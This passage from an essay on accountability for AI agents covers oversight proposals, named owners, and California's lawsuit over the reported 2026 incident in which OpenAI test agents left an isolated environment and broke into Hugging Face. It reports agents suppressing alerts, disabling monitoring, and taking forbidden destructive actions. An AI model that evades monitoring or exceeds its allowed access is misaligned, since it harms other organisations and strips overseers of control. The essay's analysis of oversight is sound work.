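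Harm can also occur when the agenda was reasonable and the software worked. Baum and colleagues hold that the person in charge still owes an explanation in that case, though not because she was at fault.

Real disputes are likely to be less clear than these categories. If the agent sends a manuscript to a journalist, the head of the group may say she had banned this, and the provider may reply that her wording was ambiguous. To settle this, an investigator would need to know which version of the agenda the agent was using and how it applied the ban. The provider usually controls the records that show this. If it can't produce them, it seems fair to presume that its software failed, much as EU courts must presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

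Companies add a further complication, because several people share the work that Baum and colleagues give to one. Entrepreneur describes an employee at a large American retailer who used AI to automate emails to customers. The instructions contained a mistake, and in less than six hours the system had wrongly told over 18,000 people that the company had cancelled their orders or refunded their money. (The story comes from a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, and the retailer is anonymous.)

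The faulty instructions were a specification failure, so the employee should have to explain them. But whoever let the system email customers without a message limit should also have to explain that decision. The system was sending over 3,000 messages an hour, too many for anyone to check. A rule to stop and ask after 100 cancellations in an hour would have halted it within about two minutes, if it sent messages at a steady rate and most were cancellations. Someone with experience of email systems might well have thought of such a rule, while an employee trying to save time on customer service might not.

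### Luck and the illusion of control

One objection is that the proposal makes responsibility depend on luck. Two managers might write equally sensible agendas, and only one might face a case that neither foresaw. Baum and colleagues accept that luck still plays a part, now in whether the agenda happens to cover the case. But they reply that each manager is answerable for what falls within her role, however the cases turn out. Luck affects only what her answer can achieve, and a manager who could not have known about the gap in her agenda has an excuse.

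In principle, this protects an unlucky manager from unfair blame. But nobody asks a manager whose agenda happened to cause no harm to explain it, and people who know that an agenda failed may find the gap obvious in hindsight. A company could reduce these problems by keeping dated versions of each agenda, with a note of what its author knew at the time, and by inspecting agendas that haven't yet led to harm.

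The other objection is that the paperwork may create an illusion of control. A company can have a documented agenda and a regular inspection schedule for every agent without changing what the agents do. Baum and colleagues concede that their proposal can't prevent this, but reply that it makes the pretence easier to detect, since an inspector can ask whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone has looked for patterns in the agent's actions. The person in charge also remains answerable even if the company treats these procedures as a formality.

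A simple test of oversight would be to count how often an inspection has led to a revision. In a study by Faas and colleagues, tutors spent months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations, and the lecturer updated the assistant only once. If nobody has revised an agent's agenda in a year, it may need no changes, but more likely nobody is reading the records.

Inspection also depends on records the agent can't interfere with. The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions OpenAI's finding that some agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The head of the research group could inspect such an agent's records every evening and still miss what it had done.

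### Named owners and senior sign-off

The law leaves many firms to organise this oversight themselves. Baum and colleagues argue that rules set in advance could help satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent is not necessarily one. Those duties probably would not apply to the retailer's email system.

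Many advisers recommend that every agent have a named human owner. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says that an agent without a name on it "shouldn't be running". The article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend the agent's work. This power is essential because without it the owner would take the blame for mistakes they could not stop. The number of agents also matters, since an employee who owns 50 of them has the same problem as the overseer with six robots on one screen.

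There is little evidence that named owners reduce mistakes. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper about what happens when companies treat agents as employees, comes closest. Managers in human resources and finance each checked five documents that contained deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee", and the rest that they came from a human employee.

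On average, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference. It did matter among the 23% of the 1,261 surveyed managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, managers who thought an AI employee had done the work caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from a tool, a drop of seven percentage points. They also held themselves less accountable by about nine points and the AI system more accountable by about eight.

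The effect appeared only in a subgroup, so other researchers should try to repeat it. If a drop of seven percentage points is a 16% decrease, those managers caught only about 44% of the errors with the "tool" label, so changing the label back would still leave more than half undetected.

Managers in this group were also 44% more likely to request another review when the label was "AI employee". That could be sensible caution or a way to leave the work to someone else. SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that requests fell from 98% to 45% when a second review was no longer free.

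Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, but their experiment did not test this. They cite earlier research showing that people examine work more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement. This gives some reason to expect that a named owner would help, provided she has time to check the agent's work and knows that someone will review how she checked it.

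Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted code before it takes effect. They may notice risks that a junior colleague would miss. However, if AI doubles the amount of code and the number of senior engineers stays the same, each change gets half as much of their attention. There seems to be no public comparison of Amazon's outages with and without the rule.

Sign-off also covers only the steps that require it. Huang describes an incident in which Amazon's coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A senior engineer who reviewed the tool's code could have stopped this only if the tool had also needed her permission to act on the live system.

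### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when its agents left a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". A coalition of 15 American states demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

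California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. It claims that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by making misleading statements about safety and allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers the community at large.

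California argues that OpenAI is responsible because it could have foreseen the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

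OpenAI's reply may help the company show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. Foreseeability depends on how many of these incidents the company knew about before July.

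### What the suit could settle

Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a learning machine's act if nobody could predict it. California argues that OpenAI knew its agents might do something like the attack on Hugging Face and tested them anyway, so the state does not need to show that anyone at the company predicted that particular attack. This resembles Lauwaert and Oimann's argument about the driver with epilepsy. If a court accepted California's argument, OpenAI couldn't escape responsibility by showing that no employee had ordered or expected the attack.

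The court could also decide what adequate oversight of such tests requires. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would probably matter more than the fines. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would be $200,000 per defendant if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. The court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

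A ruling would be less useful for judging ordinary companies that use agents. OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and chose the safeguards, so it was both the provider and the party in charge. The court wouldn't have to divide responsibility between a vendor and a customer, as a court would if the retailer's customers sued over the false cancellations. It also wouldn't have to decide which OpenAI employees, if any, were to blame.

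The state could also win on the misleading statements alone, and the court might then say little about who is responsible for the agents' actions. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations, and perhaps none will if the two sides settle.
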